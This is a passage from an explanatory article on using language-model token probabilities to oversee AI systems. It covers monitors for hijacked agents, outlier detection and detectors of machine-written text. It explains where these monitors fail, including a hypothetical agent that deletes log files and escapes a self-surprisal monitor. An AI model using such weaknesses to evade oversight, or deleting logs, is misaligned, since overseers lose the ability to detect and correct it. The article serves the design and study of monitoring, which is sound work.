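# Language-Model Probabilities as a Signal for Overseeing AI Behavior

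## How a language model scores a text, and how the score can serve oversight

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The same model can also process existing text by any author. Its output then shows how probable each token was, given everything before it, and anyone with access to these probabilities can compute a score for the whole text.

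Overseers of AI systems (developers, auditors, security teams) use that score as evidence on five kinds of question:

- Did a person write this text, or did a model, and which one?
- Did a model memorize this text from its training data?
- Is this input abnormal for the system that receives it, for instance because an attacker built it?
- Is this action abnormal for the AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) that took it?
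- What did a round of further training change in a model?

The score bears on these questions indirectly, because none of them is about probability itself. A text that a model predicts easily is not necessarily normal.

### From logits to a score

The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

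To get the probability of a whole text, multiply. Take the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.01. The probability of the text is their product, 0.001. Over a few thousand tokens such products become extremely small, so practitioners work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a text is the sum over its tokens, here 6.91 nats. "Surprisal" is a technical term, and Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal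 Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, warns against reading any feeling into it.

| Token | Scoring model | Surprisal (nats) | Reference model | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Whole text | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |

Total surprisal grows with length, so it is useless for comparing a tweet with a novel. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. A total surprisal of 6.91 over 4 tokens gives a mean of 1.73, and *e* to the power of 1.73 is 5.6. The text was roughly as hard to predict as a random pick among 5.6 equally likely tokens at every step. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on the number of tokens in a text, and different models split the same text differently. The measure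 works best for comparing models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits the text.

Entropy is the average surprisal of the candidates for the next token, weighted by their probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p. It is computed before the next token is known. In the toy vocabulary above, the entropy is 1.21 nats. If the next word is "that", its surprisal is 2.53 nats, well above the entropy; if it is "all", its surprisal is 0.82 nats. Surprisal needs to be compared with entropy because 2.5 nats is unremarkable when a dozen tokens are equally likely but very unusual when one token is nearly certain.

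The right-hand columns of the table add a second model, the reference model, as a baseline. It assigns the same probabilities as the scoring model to every token except the last, to which it gives 0.4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text under one model divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 0.001 / 0.04, or 1 to 40. Its natural logarithm is −3.69, which is the reference model's total surprisal minus the scoring model's. Tokens to which both models give the same probability cancel out, so the ratio shows where the models differ and leaves out difficulty common to both.

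### Computing a judgment and asking for one

An overseer can get a probability judgment from a language model by computing it from the output distribution, as above, or by asking the model a question such as "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" or "Is this log entry unusual?" and taking the number or verdict in its reply.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the words "The keys to the cabinet" to illustrate the difference between computing a model's judgment and asking for it. To compute the judgment, researchers give the model those words and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. To ask for it, they put the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that performed the second task perfectly would give the same answer both times, but a model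 may not do so. In the paper's experiments, the two answers agreed less as the question became less like plain next-word prediction.

Some monitors ask a model for a judgment and take the answer from its output probabilities. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran a monitor that asks a model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user never set. They then read the probability of the token "true" at the position of the verdict. This is the probability of a verdict rather than of the action, so the method belongs with those that ask a model for its judgment.

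The two disagree partly because they often measure different things. A token probability measures how likely a string is to come next, so a correct answer can have a low probability merely because there are many ways to write it. As Katz points out, "Paris" and "PARIS" split the same probability. Asking also requires the model to interpret the question, apply it to the quoted material and reply in the right format. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that failures at this extra work can hide what a small model has learned.

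*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict text, tend to be well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the continuations to which they assign a 70% probability turn out to be right. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes calibration worse. The confidence that models state in their responses tends to be too high.

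Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted linear readouts to the internal activations of open models, one to predict how often the model answers a question correctly and one to predict the confidence it states. The two readouts pointed in almost perpendicular directions, though this result concerns an internal accuracy signal rather than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is more directly relevant to token probabilities. It found that activations just after an answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence that no summary of the answer's token probabilities could account for.

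Nor does a model seem to have special access to its own numbers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared asked and computed judgments of grammar and word prediction in 21 open models. On grammar, the two agreed only weakly. A model's answers also predicted its own string probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. (Whether a model can recognize text it wrote itself is a separate matter.)

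Each method has a practical drawback for oversight. Computing a string's probability requires access to the model's token probabilities, which a vendor can withdraw. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed the ability to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before their paper was accepted. Asking the model works through any chat window and can address questions that a string's probability can't settle, such as whether the user authorized a payment. But the reply is also model behavior, so the overseer has to decide how far to trust it.

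### What the builder of a monitor has to choose

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which model and temperature produced it. The scoring model may be the watched system itself or another model. When an open model stands in for a closed one, the score measures how predictable the text is to the open model. Temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax, should also be recorded because it changes the probabilities that the same model assigns. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

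The score also depends on context, the text that comes before the tokens being scored. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no rescaling could remove the discrepancy. Conversation format matters too. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found different entropies for the same text in the assistant's turn and in the user's. A monitor that scores an agent's log without the instructions the agent received is therefore not measuring how likely the agent's actions were in their original context.

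The builder also has to decide which tokens to count and how to combine their scores. An average over a long text can hide a short anomaly. In the four-token example, the last token accounts for two thirds of the total surprisal, but adding it to 99 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each raises the perplexity only from 1.25 to 1.31. Taking the maximum, or using a moving window, keeps the anomaly visible but also picks up every typo and rare surname. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few decisive words. In their main tests, those words never accounted for the entire shift in perplexity. This is another reason to look at scores token by token, since a monitor may be reacting to something its builder did not have in mind.

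Surprisal needs a baseline because it is high for a forged instruction and also for a legitimate chemistry paper. Subtracting the model's entropy corrects for places where any continuation would have been hard to predict. A likelihood ratio against a reference model corrects for text that is difficult for both models. Both corrections have drawbacks. For example, a poorly chosen reference model adds its own biases to the score.

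The last thing to set is the threshold, the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs on training data, at the level that catches 80% of the known attacks, and keep it fixed for the test. Another common approach is to pick the level that flags a tolerable share of harmless cases, such as 1%. Tuning the threshold on the test data overstates the monitor's performance.

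### Why a good AUROC can still mean mostly false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor has a true-positive rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to avoid committing to one threshold. The curve plots one rate against the other. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, suppose three bad cases score 7, 5 and 2, and four harmless ones score 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. The bad case has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

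Notice what is missing from this definition: how common bad cases are. The person who has to read the alarms cares about precision, the share of alarms that are real, and precision depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are bad:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 sessions, catching 80% of attacks and flagging 10% of harmless sessions. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.93, which is high.

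| Share of sessions attacked | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The monitor and its AUROC are the same in every row. The top row corresponds to a laboratory test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, while a company whose agents' sessions are mostly harmless falls somewhere near the bottom.

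Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to spot intrusions, limits what an intrusion detection system can do. Tools that predict violence in criminal justice have the same problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that at an AUROC of about 0.70, a "high-risk" label is correct about 70% of the time when half the people assessed are violent, and about 10% of the time when 3% are.

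Abbasi and colleagues measured this for AI agents, using detectors that read records of tool calls. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks, also moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

Choosing a monitor by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an exploratory case with monitors that read a model's internal activations. A change in training lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false positives capped at 10%, it raised the share of bad cases caught from 0.778 to 0.811. This approach didn't reliably improve monitors, since a variant built for a 5% cap did worse than the original.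 The 10% result is still a good reason to ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate an overseer can tolerate.

The acceptable false-alarm rate may be very low. If 2% of sessions are attacks and the monitor in the table catches 80% of them, it can flag no more than 1.6% of harmless sessions if half its alarms are to be real. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls to 0.008%. A test on 1,000 harmless sessions is too small to confirm a rate that low, because a single false alarm would put the measured rate at 0.1%.

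## What mathematics says a probability score can and cannot show

A biased coin is enough to show why a probable text need not be a normal one.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times, the single most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 37,600, or a surprisal of 10.5 nats. Each tail adds ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 nats, so a particular sequence with ten tails has a surprisal of 32.5 nats and is about 3.5 billion times less likely than 100 heads. Yet anyone would suspect the coin after seeing 100 heads, but not after seeing ten scattered tails.

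This is because only one sequence is all heads, while about 17 trillion sequences contain exactly ten tails. Each of these sequences is extremely improbable, but together they account for 13% of all runs. About 94% of runs contain between 5 and 15 tails, and their surprisal lies between 21.5 and 43.5 nats. The middle of that range is 32.5 nats, which is the coin's entropy of 0.325 nats per toss times 100 tosses.

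Information theorists call such a band the typical set. For N independent draws from a source with entropy H per draw, and a small tolerance ε, it contains every sequence whose mean surprisal is within ε of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) ln P(x₁ … x_N) ≤ H + ε

With ε = 0.11, the coin's typical set contains the runs with 5 to 15 tails. As N grows, the chance that a run falls inside the set approaches 1. An all-heads run has a mean surprisal of 0.105 nats per toss at any length, so it always stays outside the set. A surprisal score can therefore be abnormally low as well as abnormally high.

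### Image models that gave unfamiliar data higher scores

This became a practical problem in 2018. Many image generators can compute the likelihood of any image, and researchers had hoped to use low likelihood to detect unfamiliar input. That year, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks, gave higher likelihood to SVHN, photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10. Later measurements put the AUROC for spotting the house numbers below 0.1, far worse than guessing, because the likelihoods separated the two collections well but ranked them in the wrong order.

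The problem also affects architectures closer to language models, such as PixelCNN, which multiplies conditional probabilities pixel by pixel, much as a language model does token by token.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that the house numbers were like the 100 heads. They pointed out that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything resembling a house number, despite the high likelihood it gives them. Their test flags a batch of M inputs if its mean surprisal is too far from the model's entropy in either direction:

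flag if | (1/M) Σ −ln p(xₘ) − H | > ε

They estimate H by the average surprisal of the training data. To set ε, they draw many batches of size M from familiar data held out of training, compute the same difference for each batch, and choose the value that 99% of the differences fall below. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers, all ten-image batches of house numbers, and about 1% of familiar batches.

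The test relies on unfamiliar data having a different average surprisal from familiar data. When the averages are similar, using larger batches barely helps. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same spread of likelihoods as pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images per batch.

Typicality is also hard to apply to a single input, because it describes a sequence of independent draws. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) addresses this by constructing sequences that meet weaker conditions and applying tests from time-series statistics. A text is already a sequence, but its tokens are not independent and the entropy changes from one position to the next, so the single fixed H used for the coin is not a suitable baseline.

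### Complexity and background

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, offered a plainer explanation: likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single color. The log-likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose as the images became simpler. Across their data sets, log-likelihood and the size of the losslessly compressed image had a correlation below −0.9 for models of CIFAR-10. Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the surprisal, both in bits per dimension:

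S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S suggests unfamiliar input. A compressor that encodes an image in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so S is a log-likelihood ratio between the compressor and the model. The method assumes that a general-purpose compressor such as PNG can stand in for a model of all possible images, with no bias toward any kind of content.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran into the same trouble with DNA. They trained a model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and used its likelihoods to pick out classes that biologists had discovered later. The AUROC was 0.626. Likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, a coarse statistic that unrelated bacteria can have in common. With the clothing pictures, the confounder was the number of black background pixels.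 Ren and colleagues corrected for such background statistics with a second model:

LLR(x) = ln p(x) − ln p₀(x)

The background model p₀ has the same architecture and trains on the same data after random substitutions, usually of 10% to 20% of the letters or pixels. The substitutions destroy specific patterns but preserve the overall statistics. A low ratio suggests unfamiliar input. This interpretation assumes that an input divides into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models predict the background equally well, so that the background cancels out of the ratio.

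| Correction | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of plain likelihood | AUROC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background model | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Background model | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Background model | Known bacteria | Later bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Compressed size | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Compressed size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
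| Compressed size | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.642 | 0.589 |

All the image results in the table come from the same type of model, PixelCNN++. The improvements are very large where plain likelihood scored unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones. They are small or negative where the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the familiar ones, as in CIFAR-100, another collection of everyday photographs. The DNA result is also weaker than it looks, because at the threshold that catches 80% of the unfamiliar fragments, the corrected score still flags 47% of the familiar ones.

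### Why a perfect model can still rank data the wrong way

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained the reversal with a standard identity. If data come from a source Q and a model P scores them, then

mean surprisal = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(x) / P(x)) over data from Q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so it measures how foreign the data are to the model. The second term is the entropy of the data source and has nothing to do with the model. The coin shows how the second term can swamp the first. Here a perfect model of the 90% coin scores tosses from four sources, with all values in nats per toss:

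| Source of the tosses | Divergence from the model | Entropy of the source | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% coin itself | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| A two-headed coin | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| A fair coin | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| A machine repeating nine heads and a tail | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

The two-headed coin is unfamiliar to the model but still gets a better score than the model's own coin. Pictures of house numbers may likewise score better than familiar photographs under a model trained on animals and vehicles, if they vary much less than those photographs. The typicality test misses the machine in the last row because the machine's output has exactly the right average surprisal, though no one who looked at the sequence would take it for coin tosses. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object more generally that the typicality test accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but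 not the entropy of the incoming data.

A likelihood ratio removes the troublesome term. When a reference model R scores the same data, H(Q) appears in both averages and cancels:

mean of [ln P(x) − ln R(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P)

This separates familiar from unfamiliar data only if P fits the familiar data well and the unfamiliar data are not much further from the reference than the familiar data are.

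An experiment supports the entropy account. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy, and the AUROC climbed from very low values to nearly 1. An overseer can't add noise only to the unfamiliar inputs, so their correction adds it to every input x in proportion to how little x resembles stored familiar examples:

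score = ln p(x + z), where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α

Here λ is the similarity to the closest stored example, as measured by a separate neural network, and α sets the overall strength. The method assumes that this network can already recognize unfamiliar images. The method worked about as well when it discarded the image and scored only the noise, so most of the information seems to come from the similarity measure and little from the likelihood.

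Other researchers blame imperfect models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a single bell curve fitted to data with more than one peak, where the curve is highest in a gap with hardly any data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, found the same in a model that had to stretch a single-peaked distribution over two clusters. Points between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the real data. Starting from a two-peaked distribution lowered that average to −40.11.

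Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation. If two collections have no images in common, a perfect model of one would give images from the other a probability of zero, but real models do not. Poor fit and differences in entropy can both contribute, and language models are exposed to both problems because they are imperfect and the texts they score vary greatly in entropy.

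*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that re-encoding continuous data, without losing any information, can change which points have the highest density. This objection applies less directly to text, because tokens are discrete and relabelling them doesn't change their probabilities.

### Every score implies an alternative

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, explains why likelihood ratios do well among these corrections. If two hypotheses are fully specified and the acceptable false-alarm rate is fixed, no test catches more real cases than the one that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the second hypothesis to the first exceeds a threshold.

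Scoring text by one model's surprisal implicitly compares the model with a second hypothesis, a source that picks every token with equal probability. For texts of equal length, ranking by surprisal gives the same order as ranking by the likelihood ratio against that source. If the model is accurate, surprisal is therefore the best possible detector of random typing, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't guarantee this for anything else. Consistent with this, Serrà and colleagues found that plain likelihood separated images of pure noise from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000 but failed badly on simple images.

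The same probability can count for or against a hypothesis, depending on the alternative. Getting 100 heads in a row is overwhelming evidence for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time over a fair coin, but it favors a two-headed coin over the 90% coin by 37,600 to 1.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to show that a better model of familiar data need not be better at detecting unfamiliar data. The probability that an input x is unfamiliar is proportional to p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In the paper's simplest example, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring values by their surprisal under the correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, because this gives −2 the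 same score as 2. Moving the model's center far to the left makes it describe the data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score then increases with the value and so ranks values in the same order as the likelihood ratio between the two curves.

The lemma requires an alternative distribution, but an overseer doesn't know the distribution of an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers substitute compressors, background models or, for text inputs, reference models, and the likelihood ratio is optimal only against the substitute. Some researchers have moved away from likelihoods altogether. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) maps inputs back to the random noise from which a generator would have built them, and tests whether that noise has the expected distribution.

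### Turning surprisal into a tail probability

Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, give raw surprisal a baseline by converting the surprisal s of an observation into the probability of a surprisal at least that large:

p = Pr(S ≥ s)

For the coin, a run with 20 tails has a surprisal of 54.5 nats. About 0.2% of runs score at least that high, so p is 0.002. If p is accurate, an overseer who flags everything with p at or below α will flag a share α of harmless cases, so the threshold directly gives the false-alarm rate.

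Computing p from the model itself would require a very accurate model. Hyndman and Frazier instead estimate p as the share of surprisals observed in the data that are at least as large as s. The model then only has to rank the most surprising observations correctly. When they drew data from a bell curve and scored them with a heavier-tailed distribution, the probabilities computed from that distribution were far too large, while those based on observed surprisals stayed close to the true values. They suggest scoring the data with two plausible models and checking whether both rank the same observations as most surprising.

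The surprisal method also finds anomalies in the middle of the data. In one simulation, 10 odd values lay in the gap between two clusters of 990 ordinary ones. A standard test based on distance from the median found none of them, and the surprisal method found 87% to 96%, depending on how p was estimated.

A low false-positive rate takes a lot of data to estimate. As a rough guide, Hyndman and Frazier recommend at least 10 observations beyond the threshold, which means 1,000 harmless cases for a false-positive rate of 1%. The 0.008% limit in the earlier example, where one session in 10,000 was an attack, would require 125,000. For smaller samples, they fit a curve from extreme-value theory, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest surprisals (typically the top 10%) and extrapolate. The reference data should also be separate from the cases under review, because ranking a set of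 logs against itself with a 1% threshold always flags 1% of them, even if all are harmless.

When an overseer pools surprisals from different situations, p measures how unusual a case is relative to the whole pool, so a routine chemistry question may stand out only because most of the other messages are about scheduling.

The probability p also covers only the upper tail. The run of 100 heads has the lowest possible surprisal, so every run scores at least as high and p is 1, the most normal value possible. Detecting this run requires a second probability for the lower tail, Pr(S ≤ s), which here is 1 in 37,600. Even a two-sided test would miss the machine that repeats nine heads and a tail, because its surprisal is in the middle of the distribution.

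### When a model scores its own text

For an AI system that writes text or takes actions, an obvious candidate for the scoring model is the system itself. The mathematics of this case is short. Suppose that in some context the model gives each possible next token w the probability p(w), and then draws a token according to those probabilities. The surprisal to expect is each token's surprisal weighted by how often the model draws that token:

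expected surprisal = Σ p(w) × (−ln p(w)) = H

The average surprisal equals the entropy, which is 1.21 nats in the toy vocabulary of "all", "the", "your" and "that". This holds at every position given the text so far, so the total surprisal of a text minus its total entropy averages zero. The derivation does not depend on what the text is about.

G. and Lindsey use this identity to define the relative excess surprise of a token, (S − H) / H, where S is its surprisal. An excess well above zero over many tokens suggests that something other than the model, in that context, chose them. If a source q wrote the passage, the average excess per token is

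KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

If someone inserts 20 words picked from the toy vocabulary with equal probability, their surprisal averages 1.59 nats per word, and their total surprisal exceeds the total entropy by about 7.5 nats. If the model generated the 20 words itself, the difference would typically be about 2.4 nats in either direction. Longer insertions are easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

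An insertion can also have a negative excess. Someone who writes "all" every time gets 0.82 nats per word, well below the entropy, for the same reason that the two-headed coin scored so well. A source that picks words with the model's own probabilities has an excess of zero, and no test of the text can distinguish it from the model.

The identity holds only if the overseer scores the text with the same context and temperature the model used to write it. If an agent's instructions are missing from that context, its own actions can look like text inserted by someone else. If the model samples at a temperature of 0.5 and the overseer scores at 1, the average surprisal in the toy example is 1.02 nats rather than 1.21, so the model's own text looks too predictable. Entropy can also change over the course of a text. When G. and Lindsey had a base model continue web text, its entropy stayed roughly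 level at a temperature of 1 but fell at lower temperatures.

The identity makes surprisal a poor signal for overseeing the model's own conduct. Suppose an agent deletes a log file with probability 0.95 and leaves it alone with probability 0.05. The entropy of this choice is 0.2 nats. Deleting the file has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, and leaving it alone has a surprisal of 3 nats. A monitor that flags high surprisal would therefore miss the deletions, which occur in 19 of 20 runs on average, and flag only the runs in which the agent leaves the file alone.

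Self-surprise can identify an action that is rare for the model in that context, but not a harmful action that the model was disposed to take, because that action is not rare for the model.

A reference model can reveal the disposition. If the reference gives deletion a probability of 0.01, compared with the agent's 0.95, each deletion has a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.95 / 0.01) = 4.6 nats. The average ratio over the agent's choices is KL(p‖r), where p is the agent's distribution and r is the reference's. Here it is 4.2 nats per decision. The reference must not share the disposition. If the reference deletes logs just as readily, or if the agent imitates the reference, the average is zero.

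## Labelled comparisons of human and machine writing

In most research on telling human from machine writing, researchers collect texts that people wrote, have a language model write others on similar topics, score both collections, and measure how well the scores separate them. Because the researchers know where every text came from, they can count the errors.

Most of the scores rest on the idea that a scoring model should assign higher probability to machine text than to human text. *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the likelihood hypothesis. The intuition is that people sometimes choose words that a model would rate unlikely. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) reports a result that fits the hypothesis. When GPT-2, an older model, scored 200 essays by people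 and 200 by GPT-4-Turbo, the machine essays clustered at lower surprisal.

Training a model to give plausible text a high probability doesn't guarantee that the text it produces will have low surprisal, although Basani and Chen argue that it does. The average surprisal of text sampled from a model, under that model, equals the model's entropy, which can be high. Other models assign the text at least as much surprisal on average. Whether the likelihood hypothesis holds therefore depends on which model wrote the text and how it selected its tokens.

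### How the main scores work

The simplest score is the mean log-probability of the tokens, which is the mean surprisal with the sign reversed. Log-rank instead uses the logarithm of each token's rank among the candidates, ordered from most to least probable. Both scores depend heavily on the kind of text, and the later methods are all attempts to correct for this.

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a text with rewordings of itself. A second model makes the rewordings by repeatedly blanking out parts of the text and filling them in again. The score is the log-probability of the original minus the average log-probability of the rewordings. According to *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), the method is based on the premise that machine text sits near a local peak of probability, so rewording it tends to make it less probable, while human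 text does not sit on such a peak. Researchers call this probability curvature.

Fast-DetectGPT (2024) drops the rewordings. At each position it takes the log-probability of the actual token and subtracts the average log-probability of a token drawn at random from the model's predictions. That average is the entropy with a minus sign, so each token contributes

ln p(wᵢ) + Hᵢ

which is the excess surprisal of the previous section with the sign reversed. The method adds up these terms and divides by their standard deviation. The random draws can also come from a second model. According to *SPADE* (2026), the original paper used GPT-J for the draws and the smaller GPT-Neo for the scoring.

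Binoculars (2024) uses two related models, typically a base model and its post-trained version. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity term, which is the average surprisal of one model's predictions under the other. Both numbers rise when the subject makes the text hard to predict. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

*DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each candidate for the next token, starting with the most probable. Each segment is as long as the candidate's probability. The actual token falls somewhere on this line, and a histogram of the positions of all the tokens in a text shows which part of the model's predictions they came from. If the text was sampled from the scoring model's own unmodified probabilities, the histogram is flat apart from random variation. If the histogram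 is higher on the left, the text uses probable tokens more often than such sampling would.

In the toy vocabulary from the first section, which has an entropy of 1.2 nats, the scores for a single token look like this:

| Next word | Probability | Log-probability | Log-rank | Fast-DetectGPT term | DMAP interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
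| your | 0.15 | −1.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| that | 0.08 | −2.5 | 1.4 | −1.3 | 0.92 to 1 |

### A software default behind the early results

The first papers on these detectors reported excellent results, and many later papers have claimed AUROCs above 0.99. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida point out in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* that such claims typically assume fixed settings for generating the machine text.

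Several papers, including those on DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, reported one of those settings incorrectly. They described pure sampling, in which the generator draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. But the researchers had accidentally left on a default in the commonly used Hugging Face software that restricted the draw to the 50 most probable tokens. Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues discovered the error because the DMAP histograms had the wrong shape. Cutting off the improbable tokens makes machine text more probable, and the detectors use high probability as a sign of machine writing.

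They then repeated the tests with three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B) on news, encyclopedia and story data. Binoculars had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95 with the 50-token limit, but only between 0.33 and 0.49 with pure sampling. Under pure sampling, the AUROCs for all 27 combinations of the three detectors, three models and three data sets were below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.20, because the machine text looked less probable than the human text.

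The direction follows from the formula for the excess surprisal of inserted text, KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p). When one base model scores text from another of similar entropy, the two entropies nearly cancel and the positive divergence remains, so the text looks too surprising.

Reversing the score would not help, because chatbots deviate in the other direction. In the histograms, text from ChatGPT and from the post-trained version of Mistral overused tokens to which the scoring model assigned high probability. The DMAP paper by Kempton and colleagues traces this to post-training data through a small experiment. They trained Pythia models on the same conversations with answers written by humans, by Llama at a temperature of 1, or by Llama at 0.7. Only the models trained on the 0.7 answers, which already favored likely tokens because of the low temperature, overused likely tokens. So the likelihood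 hypothesis seems to describe a side effect of how companies train and run chatbots. A company can change those practices without meaning to affect detection.

### Detection of newer models

The Simpson's paradox paper by Kempton and colleagues, from May 2026, tests whether the side effect has faded. It uses three collections:

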